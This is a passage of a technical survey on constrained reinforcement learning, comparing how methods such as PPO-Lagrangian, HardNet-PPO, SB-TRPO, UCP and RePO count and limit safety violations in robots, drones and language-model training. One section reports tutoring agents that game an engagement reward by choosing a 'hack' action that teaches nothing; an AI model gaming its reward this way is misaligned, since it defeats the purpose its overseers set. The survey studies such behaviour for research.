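The correction is approximate because some deferred missions also violate limits. None of the 14,567 test missions in which the attack aircraft stayed on the ground had a violation, but 386 of the 1,695 missions that launched without passing the point of commitment did. Most of those 386 were in tests of ASCPO, which is how it could defer more than 80% of missions and still have a high violation fraction.

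A policy that always stands down would rank first on violations alone. In the tests, it had no violations in 1,000 missions but earned a reward of 0.340. PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.581 and HardNet-PPO 0.574 when each used its most probable plan.

In seed 0, HardNet-PPO deferred the attack in two of the five scenarios, although both had an effective attack plan with no violations in 200 test missions. Plain PPO found such a plan for one of them, Basin Ridge, in two of three seeds. While it was learning the plan in those seeds, its violation rate in that scenario peaked at 67.5% and 70.5%.

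HardNet-PPO's ration rules out such a phase. In seeds 0 and 2 of Basin Ridge, it attacked in only 58 and 64 of its 1,200 exploration missions, and 55 and 54 of those attacks violated a limit, so it had almost no safe attacks to learn from. In seed 1, its early exploration happened to lead to the safe plan. It attacked 301 times during exploration, with 46 violations, and then in 397 of the 400 missions of the final phase, with none.

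The three runs had similar numbers of violations in total (332, 317 and 327), even though one agent found the safe plan and the other two gave up. The deferral rate can also be misleading. In the other difficult scenario, HardNet-PPO's seed 1 policy attacked in all 200 test missions without a violation, but destroyed no target. A comparison therefore needs a measure of success as well as the number of violations and the deferral rate.

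### Filtering actions only at evaluation

A filter that blocks unsafe actions can make a finished policy safe without preventing any violations during training. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) studied this with tutoring agents that choose a student's next activity. The agents are rewarded for engagement, so they can earn reward by choosing activities that teach nothing.

In Olukola and Rahimi's simplest test, the agent makes one choice per episode. A "hack" action earns 1 but violates a constraint, while a "progress" action earns 0.6 and is safe. They trained each method for 20,000 episodes with 10 seeds. By the end, an unconstrained agent violated the constraint in 99.8% of episodes. A second agent trained the same way, and a filter blocked its unsafe action only during evaluation, so the filter did not change its violations during training.

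The filtered agent also performed badly, with an average reward of 0.0005, because it had learned to choose only the action that the filter blocked. Olukola and Rahimi's method, MC-CPO, applies constraints during training by combining a Lagrangian penalty with a mask that hides topics until the student has mastered their prerequisites. In the last 1,000 episodes, its reward was 0.600 and its violation rate was 0.07%.

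One table in the paper lists a violation rate of zero for the filtered agent under the label "train", but according to the text, the filter acts only during evaluation. The zero is presumably the rate with the filter switched on. A reader who relied on the table alone would conclude that filtering prevents violations during training.

The ranking of methods can reverse between training and evaluation. In a longer task with five topics, the unconstrained agent chose the hack action with 93% probability by the end of training, compared with 30% for MC-CPO. Filtering the unconstrained agent's actions reduced this probability to zero at evaluation. Filtering therefore looks better than MC-CPO at evaluation but much worse during training. MC-CPO also had a higher reward than the filtered agent, 3.54 versus 2.94.

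Olukola and Rahimi also ran larger experiments with neural networks, but they evaluated the filtered and unconstrained agents with the same mask. The two agents therefore have identical scores, so these experiments don't show what the filter contributes.

### What the OmniSafe benchmarks measure

OmniSafe, the library that includes an independent version of Simmer, would be a natural place to compare training violations. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists PPO and TRPO versions of the Lagrangian method, Sauté, Simmer and early termination. The methods share much of their code, so differences between them are less likely to come from unrelated implementation details. For example, a user can turn a standard constrained task into a Sauté task by replacing only the adapter, a layer between the environment and the learning algorithm.

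The published scores, including those for Simmer PPO in OmniSafe's on-policy benchmark, are averages of reward and cost. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* gives means and standard deviations from 10 rounds of evaluation over several seeds, with a cost limit of 25. According to OmniSafe's *Base On-policy Algorithms*, the main training function returns the average reward, cost and length of episodes in the final epoch. These averages are not enough to calculate how many trajectories violated the constraints.

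OmniSafe's *Case Study* comes closer to measuring the fraction of trajectories that violate constraints. It considers the largest violation and how often costs stay below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian had large extreme violations. PID-Lagrangian's were much smaller, and Sauté PPO's were also smaller. How often costs stay below the limit gives the violation fraction only if each cost is for a single trajectory. If the costs are epoch averages, an epoch with a mean of 20 counts as safe even if a third of its trajectories exceeded the limit of 25.

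Moghimi and Ávila Pires ran several OmniSafe methods again as baselines for their own agent, though not Simmer. They trained each method with five seeds and tested each policy on 1,000 runs. These are the mean rewards and costs on six of their 22 tasks, with a cost limit of 25:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: cost | Sauté PPO: reward | Sauté PPO: cost | Early-terminated PPO: reward | Early-terminated PPO: cost |
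|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 16.0 | 21.1 | 6.2 | 21.1 | 15.7 | 18.4 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.3 | 24.4 | 0.6 | 28.1 | 6.9 | 25.2 |
| PointCircle1 | 47.2 | 22.0 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 32.3 | 13.4 |
| CarGoal1 | 14.8 | 22.6 | 9.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 18.4 |
| CarButton2 | 0.4 | 52.7 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 4.2 | 25.9 |
| HalfCheetah (speed limit) | 3,024 | 17.3 | 2,793 | 17.1 | 2,092 | 9.9 |

PPO-Lagrangian and Sauté PPO have the same mean cost on PointGoal1, 21.1. By Markov's inequality, either method's violation fraction could be anywhere from 0% to 84%, so the table cannot show which method had fewer violating runs.

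If the mean is above 25, some runs must have gone over budget. Sauté PPO aims to keep every trajectory within budget, but its mean was above 25 on six of the 16 navigation tasks. Its results were much better in the *Sauté RL* paper, but that paper used fixed layouts instead of the random ones used here.

On five navigation tasks, early-terminated PPO had a mean cost between 25.2 and 25.9, only slightly over the budget of 25, but many of its runs may have violated the constraint. The 95% intervals were no wider than ±0.2, and such uniform costs suggest that the test runs also ended as soon as they went over 25. If they did, and a step can cost at most 1, no run could cost more than 26, so a mean of 25.9 would require at least 90% of runs to go over budget. If the last step could cost 2, at least 45% must have gone over. On CarButton2, early-terminated PPO has half the mean cost of PPO-Lagrangian,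 but it may well have more violating runs.

All these figures come from finished policies, so even if they included violation fractions, they would not show how often the methods went over budget during training.

### What a fair comparison needs

Violation counts are comparable only if the budget and the environment are the same. Moghimi and Ávila Pires note that several earlier papers changed the simulation time step in Safety-Gymnasium or switched off its random layouts. Either change can greatly affect reward and cost, so results from those papers are not directly comparable with theirs, even on tasks with the same name.

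The methods should also train for the same number of steps. If their trajectories differ in length, as with early termination, a comparison needs both the number of violating trajectories and the violation fraction. Bagci and colleagues gave every learner 8,000 missions, and HardNet-PPO's total included the 2,000 used to check its classifiers. PPO-Lagrangian's penalty weight was still rising at the end of every run, so its violations might have fallen further with more missions.

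The underlying algorithm can matter more than the treatment of the constraint. On CarGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 14.8 and a mean cost of 22.6. Moghimi and Ávila Pires built an agent on soft actor-critic that also used a Lagrangian method to limit the average cost, and it had a reward of 36.7 and a mean cost of 19.2. They attribute part of such gains to standard techniques, such as predicting the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only its mean. A new safety method that started from the stronger algorithm would therefore beat PPO-Lagrangian even if its treatment of the constraint added nothing.

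An agent can avoid violations by doing less, so the fairest comparison is between methods that reach a similar reward. HardNet-PPO and PPO-Lagrangian had nearly the same test reward, but HardNet-PPO had 976 training violations over the three seeds and PPO-Lagrangian had 3,430. FOCOPS had 1,702 violations, fewer than PPO-Lagrangian, but its test reward was only 0.500. Another option is to count each method's violations before it first reaches a chosen reward.

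Exploration noise also affects the number of violations. During training, an agent picks its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, whereas tests often use only the most probable action. PPO-Lagrangian's finished policies violated a limit in 12 of 3,000 test missions when they used the most probable plan, but in 174 when they picked plans at random. For HardNet-PPO the numbers were 16 and 19. PPO-Lagrangian therefore looks slightly safer than HardNet-PPO when both use the most probable plan, but far less safe when both pick at random. Testing one method with random choices and the other with the most probable ones would not show which is safer.

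Violations have to be counted from the first training trajectory. In seed 1, PPO-Lagrangian's violation fraction was 13.7% over all of training but only 4.0% over the last 1,000 missions. MC-CPO's 0.07% covers only the last 1,000 episodes, so it leaves out the early violations that raised its penalty.

Finally, a comparison needs enough seeds because the violation count, though exact for a finished run, can vary widely between runs of the same method. Plain PPO's violation fraction ranged from 34.5% to 54.1% in the mission study. For PPO-Lagrangian, treating all 24,000 missions as one sample gives a 95% interval of 14.3% ± 0.4 percentage points, which is much too narrow because missions in the same run depend on the same learning process. Treating the three runs as the sample gives ±7.8 points. The interval for FOCOPS is 7.1% ± 1.0 points, so the two methods' intervals overlap although their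 averages differ greatly. With ten seeds and the same spread between runs, PPO-Lagrangian's interval would shrink to about ±2.2 points.

A single training run can also account for most of an average. For the agent on PointCircle2 with a mean cost of 4.1, Moghimi and Ávila Pires report an interval of ±0.2 in one table, apparently from pooling all 5,000 test runs. Another table gives ±8.9, calculated from the five training seeds. Costs cannot be negative, so the interval can be that wide only if one seed contributes at least about two thirds of the total cost. The agent's 6.7% violation fraction may therefore come mostly from one bad training run.

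A small number of seeds is more informative when every method faces the same random conditions. Bagci and colleagues gave all learners the same sequence of mission layouts within each seed, so the methods can be compared seed by seed. HardNet-PPO had the fewest training violations in all three seeds.

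## When probability one is impossible, hard to compute or stricter than needed

In the OmniSafe tests above, Sauté PPO's mean cost was over budget on six of 16 navigation tasks, although the method aims to keep every trajectory within budget. Better training might fix some of these cases. But on some tasks no policy can satisfy an almost-sure constraint, and on others a suitable policy exists but takes far too long to compute. In such cases, a slightly different requirement, such as a limit on the probability or size of an overrun, may be more useful.

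### Noise without an upper limit

Suppose a drone must hover near a wall for 1,000 steps without touching it. At each step, the wind pushes it toward or away from the wall by a random distance, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 meters. If the drone aims to stay 0.4 meters from the wall, it touches the wall in 3.1% of trajectories. At 0.5 meters the share falls to 0.03%, and at 1 meter it is below one in 10²⁰.

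A normal distribution has no upper limit, so the probability of a violation is positive at every distance and no policy satisfies the almost-sure constraint. The constraint also gives no reason to prefer a distance of 1 meter to 0.4 meters, since both policies fail it.

Real gusts have a maximum strength. If the designer cuts the distribution off at 0.6 meters, every distance greater than that is almost surely safe. Whether the task has a solution then depends on the cutoff, which is hard to determine from data because a push of more than 0.6 meters occurs about once in a billion steps under the normal distribution.

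The policy itself can also add unlimited noise. Algorithms such as PPO usually draw a robot's actions from a normal distribution, so every range of actions has a positive probability. If any of those ranges leads to a violation from a state the robot can reach, the policy is not almost surely safe while it explores. Having the trained policy always take its most probable action removes this source of risk, but the risk from wind remains.

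### Keeping the running total within budget

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study how hard it is to compute a policy that is safe with probability one. They require the budget, which they call B, to hold at every step:

P(c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every step k) = 1.

If costs are never negative, this anytime constraint is the same as the almost-sure constraint on the total. The two differ if the agent can regain part of its budget. Suppose a car has a 50-liter tank, and its route uses 60 liters before the first filling station, where it takes on 40. Its final total is 60 − 40 = 20 liters, within the budget, but it runs out of fuel before reaching the station.

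McMahan and Zhu solve the problem exactly by adding the running total to the state. Starting from a total of zero, their algorithm lists every combination of state and total that the agent can reach without taking an action that might push the total above B. The result is an unconstrained Markov decision process, which any standard algorithm can solve. Sauté also adds the budget to the state, but it lets the agent exceed the budget and then penalizes it. McMahan and Zhu remove the unsafe actions instead, so nobody has to choose a penalty, but their method requires knowing which costs each action can cause.

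The amount of computation depends on how many different total costs are possible. If each step costs 0 or 1 and the budget is 25, there are only 26. But if the costs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination has a different total, so the number of totals can double with each step. Fifteen steps give 32,768 totals, and 30 steps give over a billion. On test problems with random costs, McMahan and Zhu's exact method took around a minute for 15 steps.

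### Why the exact problem is hard

McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem itself is NP-hard, so this growth is not just a weakness of one algorithm. A fast algorithm for all cases would also give fast solutions to a very large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

The proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks which items to pack for the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose a robot can accept or decline one item at each step, and accepting an item adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost. With a cost budget of 10, the robot might see three items with weights 6, 5 and 5 and values 7, 5 and 5. If it accepts the first, neither of the others fits and it earns 7, but if it declines the first and accepts the other two, it earns 10. A method that always found the best policy would therefore solve every knapsack problem, even though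 this task has only one state, two actions and no randomness.

Allowing random policies doesn't make the problem easier. If a random policy satisfies the constraint with probability one, every action it might take is safe, so the robot can always take the best of those actions without losing reward or exceeding the budget. Under an average constraint, the best policy may have to be random, but linear programming can find it efficiently.

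With two budgets, accepting a good policy instead of the best one does not make the problem easier. The partition problem asks for a way to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For example, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 add up to 30 and can be split into 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4. McMahan and Zhu turn this into a task where the agent assigns each number to one of two budgets, each equal to half the total. A policy can stay within both budgets only if it splits the numbers evenly, so finding any safe policy solves the partition problem. An algorithm guaranteed to reach only 1% of the best reward would still have to return a safe policy, so it would be just as hard to build.

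These are worst-case results. The partition argument requires two budgets, because with only one, the robot in the knapsack task can always stay within it by declining everything. The knapsack argument requires costs with many digits, because when costs are small whole numbers, few totals are possible and the exact method is fast.

### Allowing a small overrun

The problem becomes much easier if the agent may slightly exceed the budget. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, where H is the number of steps and ε is the overrun they allow. They then solve the rounded problem exactly.

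With 100 steps and ε = 1, the unit is 0.01, so a cost of 0.378 counts as 0.37. Rounding removes less than 0.01 per step, or less than 1 over the trajectory. A policy that keeps the rounded total within B therefore keeps the true total within B + ε, with probability one. The best such policy also earns at least as much reward as the best policy for the original budget, because rounding down never pushes a safe policy over budget. If each step costs at most 1, the algorithm has to track only about 10,000 totals, while the exact method might have to track up to 2¹⁰⁰.

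The overrun can also be a percentage of the budget. With a unit of εB/H, the true total stays within B(1 + ε). Both versions run in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and the largest possible cost of a step is limited. For B + ε, this cost must be at most polynomial in the size of the task. For B(1 + ε), it can be a polynomial multiple of the budget, which is a mild condition for a car that can't burn more than a full tank on one road. Costs with unlimited noise exceed both limits.

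If the budget must hold strictly, the same algorithm can run with a budget of B − ε, so that the total stays within B even with the overrun. But the reward then matches only that of the best policy for the smaller budget, which can be far worse than the best policy for B. Suppose a robot has only one job available, which is worth 100 and uses the whole budget. Reducing the budget by any amount lowers the best reward from 100 to 0.

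In McMahan and Zhu's tests on random knapsack tasks with 10 to 50 steps, the strict version earned nearly as much as the version with an overrun of up to 10%, even in the worst of ten trials. In their timing tests, which had up to 100 steps, the running time was about two seconds with ε = 0.1 and less than a thousandth of a second with ε = 1. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because, with a budget of 100 and every cost between 0 and 1, the rounding unit was at least 1 and practically every cost rounded down to zero.

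A small certain overrun is easier to accept than a small probability of a large one if the budget includes a margin. For example, a driver who has 50 liters of fuel and sets the budget at 48 and ε at 2 never runs out. The same reasoning applies to any budget that is an estimate, such as the wear a joint can take before it needs service.

These guarantees cover the finished policy. How to learn a safe policy without violating constraints during training is an important open question, according to McMahan and Zhu.

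### Zero cost: SB-TRPO

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that the limit should be zero for some hazards, such as collisions with people, because nobody can name an acceptable number. They also object that using a positive limit confuses the safety requirement with a setting that helps training. In their experience, the cost an agent must incur to make progress ranges from about 17 per trajectory on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on others.

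With a limit of zero, an average constraint is equivalent to an almost-sure one, so existing algorithms apply in principle, but they have trouble with it in practice. A Lagrangian method lowers its penalty weight only when the average cost is under the limit. The average can't be below zero, so the weight can't fall, even if it gets too high. If the weight starts low, the agent may behave unsafely for a long time.

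With a cost limit of zero, CPO may have to use nearly every update to reduce cost, without regard to reward.

Wagner and colleagues use a small example to show how CPO gets stuck. A robot can stay in a hallway or enter a room, which earns a reward of 1. Once inside, it either leaves safely or breaks a vase. The best policy is to enter every time and never break the vase. Suppose the untrained robot enters with probability 0.5 and, once inside, breaks the vase with probability 0.5. CPO reduces the expected number of broken vases by making the robot both enter less often and act more carefully inside. As long as the robot might still break the vase, CPO never makes it enter more often, because that would break more vases on average. The robot may end up safe, but its average reward per trajectory never exceeds 0.5.

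SB-TRPO, short for safety-biased trust region policy optimization, asks each update for only part of the possible cost reduction. Let c* be the lowest expected cost of any policy within distance δ of the current policy πₖ. The new policy is the solution to

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ J_C(πₖ) − β·(J_C(πₖ) − c*),

again within distance δ. The safety bias β is between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 10, the lowest cost within reach is 6 and β is 0.75, the update must lower the cost by at least 3. Among the policies with a cost of 7 or less, it picks the one with the highest reward. Setting β to 1 gives CPO's update.

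In the vase example, this leaves room for the robot to enter more often. If each update may change the policy by a divergence of 0.01, summed over an average trajectory, the first updates have these results:

| | Enters the room | Knocks over the vase once inside | Broken vases per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| After CPO's update | 46% | 42% | 0.19 |
| After SB-TRPO's update (β = 0.75) | 51% | 40% | 0.21 |

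CPO reduces the cost faster, but it does so partly by keeping the robot out of the room.

For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind make the cost converge to its lowest possible value for any β above zero. If β is less than 1, the reward also converges to the highest value achievable at that cost. But the cost reaches zero only in the limit, because the distance between policies becomes infinite if an update removes an action completely. After any finite number of updates, the robot in the example still has some chance of knocking over the vase.

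Exact updates are impossible with neural networks, so the practical version computes two steps, a reward step that raises reward as fast as possible and a cost step that lowers cost as fast as possible. It then mixes them, using just enough of the cost step to meet the required cost reduction. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1, the cost step would lower it by 4, and β is 0.75, so the mix must lower the cost by 0.75 × 4 = 3. A mix of 20% reward step and 80% cost step changes the cost by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3. If the two steps do not conflict too much, a small enough step in the mixed direction improves both safety and reward.

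### How close SB-TRPO gets to zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including five navigation tasks at the hardest level. Every method trained for 20 million steps with five seeds, and the other methods had a cost limit of zero. The table gives the share of trajectories without any cost at the end of training, and the "safe reward", which is the mean reward when every trajectory with any cost counts as 0:

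| Task | SB-TRPO: no cost | SB-TRPO: safe reward | CPO: no cost | CPO: safe reward | PPO-Lagrangian: no cost | PPO-Lagrangian: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | 7.5 |
| Point Push | 79% | 0.33 | 77% | −1.2 | 59% | −0.29 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.38 | 93% | −1.3 | 65% | −0.13 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 1.6 | 86% | −1.3 | 47% | 1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 1.4 | 82% | −0.73 | 45% | 1.2 |
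| Hopper (speed limit) | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 | 58% | 510 |
| Swimmer (speed limit) | 98% | 48 | 99% | −3.8 | 57% | 18 |

CPO was safer than SB-TRPO on three of the five navigation tasks, but its reward was negative on four of the five, so it made no useful progress on those four. As the vase example suggests, CPO's updates on Car Circle were mostly at right angles to the direction of higher reward or pointed away from it. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly 60 to 70 degrees from that direction.

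When rewards are negative, a violation improves the safe reward. On Point Goal, for example, CPO's ordinary mean reward was −1.5, but its safe reward was −1.3.

SB-TRPO still fails to meet the almost-sure constraint on the harder tasks. About a third of its trajectories on the two goal tasks had some cost. On Point Goal the mean cost was 18, which would satisfy the benchmark's usual limit of 25, but the trajectories with any cost must have averaged about 56. The 100% safety figure on the Hopper task is rounded, since the mean cost was slightly above zero. No method came close to perfect safety on the goal and push tasks. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy estimates are partly responsible, and recommend extra safeguards when such a policy is deployed.

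They don't try to limit violations during training, which they assume takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. On Car Goal, 20 million steps make up 20,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. If the final violation fraction of 34% had applied from the start, about 6,800 of those trajectories would have violated the constraints.

A limit of zero therefore suits hazards where any violation is unacceptable, if the agent can practice where violations do no harm. It is the wrong choice if the task can't be done without some cost. SB-TRPO would then converge to the lowest possible cost, even if a little more cost would earn much more reward. It also has no direct way to set a positive budget.

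### Bounded probability: learning on humanoids and drones

If noise makes zero violations impossible, a chance constraint can still limit how often they happen. With an allowed violation probability of 1%, for example, the drone can hover at 0.5 meters but not at 0.4 meters.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres and colleagues develop a training method for such constraints, called RSGF-RL (robust safe gradient flow-based reinforcement learning). It checks each change that PPO proposes to the policy's parameters. Let v be the policy's current violation probability minus the allowed probability, so that v is negative when the policy is within the limit, and let ∇v be its gradient, which predicts how v changes with the parameters. If PPO proposes a change g, the method makes the change ξ that is closest to g and satisfies

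a·v + ∇v·ξ + (b/2)·‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where a and b are positive constants. If the policy is well within the limit, the first term is negative and ξ may raise the violation probability a little. At the limit, ξ must not raise it, and beyond the limit ξ has to lower it. The last term restricts the size of the change, because the gradient is a good prediction only for small changes. If PPO's own proposal satisfies the condition, the method leaves it alone.

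The main guarantee here covers training, unlike the guarantees for SB-TRPO. If the first policy is within the limit, with high probability every later policy stays within the limit plus a margin. The margin consists of estimation errors and shrinks if the agent collects more trajectories per update or uses less biased estimates. If both the allowed probability and the margin were 1%, a training run of 10,000 trajectories would average at most about 200 violations. If the first policy exceeds the limit, the excess shrinks with each update until only the margin is left.

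The formula requires about 226,000 trajectories per update to estimate the violation probability to within 0.01 at each of 1,000 updates, with a 5% risk of missing that accuracy at least once. Estimating the gradient can take far more, because the number needed grows with the number of policy parameters. Each update in the squatting and crawling experiments used about 98,000 steps, equivalent to fewer than 200 full trajectories.

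Mestres and colleagues acknowledge this gap between theory and practice. They also found that the chance constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because a single 0 or 1 for a whole trajectory provides little information. In their experiments they therefore limited an expected cost that is high for each unsafe step and slightly negative for each safe one. Discounting weakens the resulting guarantee, by a factor of about 30 for a humanoid trajectory of 500 steps. The intended violation probability of 10% becomes a bound of 300%, which doesn't restrict the actual rate.

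The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. A simulated Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl, each under its own safety limits. When walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 meters above the ground, limit how far it leaned, and keep its center of pressure between its feet. A small Crazyflie drone learned to fly to changing targets while staying at least 0.1 meters from obstacles, some of which flew toward it.

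Mestres and colleagues tracked the fraction of trajectories with at least one violation throughout training, using five seeds per method. They plotted this fraction but did not state totals. On the walking task, the humanoid had substantially fewer violations with their method than with plain PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. On the squatting task, their method was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it earned more reward than CPO and about the same as PPO-Lagrangian. The drone kept a low violation fraction throughout training. Plain PPO earned more reward on the drone task but was less safe, even though its reward included penalties for coming too close to obstacles.

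On the squatting task, plain PPO with a well-weighted safety penalty did about as well as the new method. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and increasing the penalties on the drone task made training unstable. The finished policies worked on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training, and all the violations during training happened in simulation.

A chance constraint fits when a violation is a single clear event, such as a robot falling, and someone can say how many are acceptable. The right probability to allow then depends on how often the robot will run. If it makes ten trips a day, allowing a 10% chance of falling per trip means about one fall a day, while allowing a 1 in 10,000 chance means about one every three years.

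### Bounded excess: utility-constrained policies

Because a chance constraint ignores how far a trajectory goes over budget, an agent that has gone over has no reason to stop there. Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit the expected excess over the budget b instead:

E[max(C − b, 0)] ≤ ε.

A trajectory within budget adds zero to this average, so the agent gains nothing by making safe trajectories safer. If ε is zero, this becomes the almost-sure constraint, because the excess is never negative.

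Their method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), subtracts the excess from the reward with a Lagrangian weight λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average excess − ε)),

where η is a learning rate. The small tolerance ε keeps λ from getting stuck. Without it, λ could only rise, just like the penalty weight of a Lagrangian method with a cost limit of zero. With it, λ falls again when the average excess is below ε.

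UCP's critic predicts the whole distribution of future rewards and costs, because the mean cost isn't enough to choose an action. Suppose the budget is 25. A cost that is always 20 never exceeds it, but a cost that is 0 or 40 with equal probability has the same mean and an expected excess of 7.5. Training uses random starting budgets, and the method learns a separate λ for each, because a tight budget usually needs a heavier penalty than a loose one.

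Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained a risk-neutral variant that differs only in its constraint, which limits the mean cost. These are the results of the finished policies on the CarGoal1 task with a budget of 25:

| | Limit on the excess (UCP) | Limit on the mean (risk-neutral variant) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 33.3 | 34.0 |
| Mean cost | 11.0 | 24.4 |
| Trajectories over budget | 9.4% | 36.4% |
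| Mean cost of those trajectories | 31.4 | 46.0 |
| Expected excess | 0.6 | 7.6 |

The last row follows from the two rows above it. UCP reduced the violation fraction by about three quarters and the expected excess by more than 90%, with only 2% less reward. The comparison is clean because both agents use the same critic, inputs and underlying algorithm.

The expected excess doesn't determine the fraction of trajectories that violate the constraint, though. It is 0.6 if 60% of trajectories go over budget by 1, and also if 0.6% go over by 100, so a user who cares about the number of violations still has to count them.

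The agent can also miss a very strict target. On CarGoal2, a harder task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested a version of the method with separate budgets for driving through hazards, touching vases and setting vases in motion. With all three budgets at zero, the agent still had a mean total cost of 4.3, and its reward was about zero. The limit on setting vases in motion mattered most for the task. Raising only that budget to 25 increased the reward to 6.6, while raising only the hazard budget to 25 increased it to 2.4. With a budget of 15 for each kind of cost, the agent had a reward of 14.2 and a mean total cost of 12.5. The ordinary version, which has one budget for the total, had a reward of 12.5 and a cost of 17.2.

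Limiting the excess is a better fit than requiring probability one when harm grows with the size of the excess, as when a company pays for each minute that a delivery robot returns late. Limiting the excess is a poor fit when crossing the limit does all the damage at once, as when a battery runs out.

### Learning from recorded data

All of these methods have the agent try actions and observe the cost, so they can't be used where even the first violations would be unacceptable. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of the Singapore Strait, where large ships share narrow lanes. An agent can't learn by trial and error there, but the ships constantly transmit their position, speed and heading. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on such records alone. The agent doesn't act until training ends, so the training causes no new violations.

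Brahmanage and Kumar's method, budget-conditioned reachability, first learns which actions are affordable and only then which of them earn the most reward. For every state s and action a, it estimates Q*(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve after taking that action. With a remaining budget of δ, the agent may take only actions with

Q*(s, a) ≤ δ.

If a ship has a remaining budget of 3, and turning left leads to an expected future cost of at least 4 while slowing down leads to at least 1, the ship has to slow down. These estimates do not depend on the reward or on the policy the agent is learning, whereas a Lagrangian method has to adjust its penalty weight whenever the policy changes, which can make training unstable. Because the budget is an input, the same estimates work for any budget.

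If the environment has no randomness and the estimates are exact, the agent can subtract each cost from its budget, as Sauté does, and never take an action that would exceed what remains. Every trajectory then stays within budget.

Randomness changes this, because Q* is an average. The delivery robot's shortcut has a 1% chance of leading into a ditch, where the robot would take 1 unit of damage from the fall and another from climbing out. The shortcut's expected damage is 0.02, so a robot with a budget of 0.5 may take it. If it falls in, its remaining budget is −0.5, and climbing out would use another 1. No action then fits the budget, so the rule can't be used to choose one. Under an almost-sure constraint, the robot would need a budget of at least 2 to take the shortcut.

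For random environments, Brahmanage and Kumar therefore replace the exact remaining budget with a quantity that they update so that the policy satisfies a limit on the expected cost. Individual trajectories can still exceed the budget. In experiments on standard offline benchmarks and on navigation with real ship data, the method matched or outperformed earlier methods while keeping the average cost within the limit.

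Offline learning is the natural choice when records are plentiful and experiments are ruled out, but its results depend on what the records contain. The method learns only from actions in the data, so it can't discover a safer maneuver that no ship in the records has made. It also has little basis for estimating the cost of rare accidents if the records contain none.

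## Limits on each response in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so each response is a trajectory. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which the model samples from its probability distribution. Adding the token to the text gives the next state, so the environment is deterministic. The trajectory ends when the model produces an end marker or the response reaches a maximum length.

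The safety cost of a response comes from a cost model, a second neural network that learns from human judgments to score how harmful a response is. The cost model is used because harm in a text can't be detected directly, the way a simulator can detect contact with a hazard. A response violates the constraint if its score exceeds the budget.

### A limit on the average over prompts

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to earn high rewards. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model R on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model C on separate judgments of harm.

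As Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe it, the cost model also learns from labels that mark responses as safe or unsafe. A score of C corresponds to a probability of

e^C / (1 + e^C)

that a person would label the response unsafe. A score of 0 means 50% and a score of 5 means more than 99%. Responses with a score of at most 0 count as safe, so the limit is the point where the two labels are equally likely.

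Ideally, every response y to every prompt x would satisfy C(x, y) ≤ 0. *Safe RLHF* describes this as a challenge to guarantee and limits the expected cost over prompts and responses instead:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ 0.

A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight on cost during training to keep the average cost at or below zero. Costs can be negative, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones, which Peng and colleagues call "safety compensation". If costs were never negative, the limit on the average would be as strict as an almost-sure one. In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The mean of −2.5 satisfies the constraint, although the second response is unsafe. One model had an average cost below zero before they trained it further, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe.

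Several later methods strengthen the guarantee but still constrain only the average over responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that training will, with high probability, produce a model that satisfies the constraint. This probability is not the share of the model's responses that are safe. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that developers deploy the last model from a training run, so a guarantee about the average over the run is often not enough. Its method reduces the oscillations in Lagrangian training to make the last model reliable.

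### Penalizing every unsafe response

Peng and colleagues' method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. It maximizes

E[R − λ·max(C, 0)] − β·KL,

where KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting version and β sets the weight on that distance. In the example with costs of −10 and 5, the penalized average is 2.5 instead of −2.5. The rectified cost is never negative, so its mean can be zero only if the model almost never gives an unsafe response.

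*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses a rectified penalty, but it averages before rectifying, so its penalty is max(E[C], 0), which is zero in the same example. The paper rejects limits on each response because they would require optimizing against the worst violation, which it describes as brittle. RePO avoids much of this difficulty by penalizing the mean of all violations rather than the largest one.

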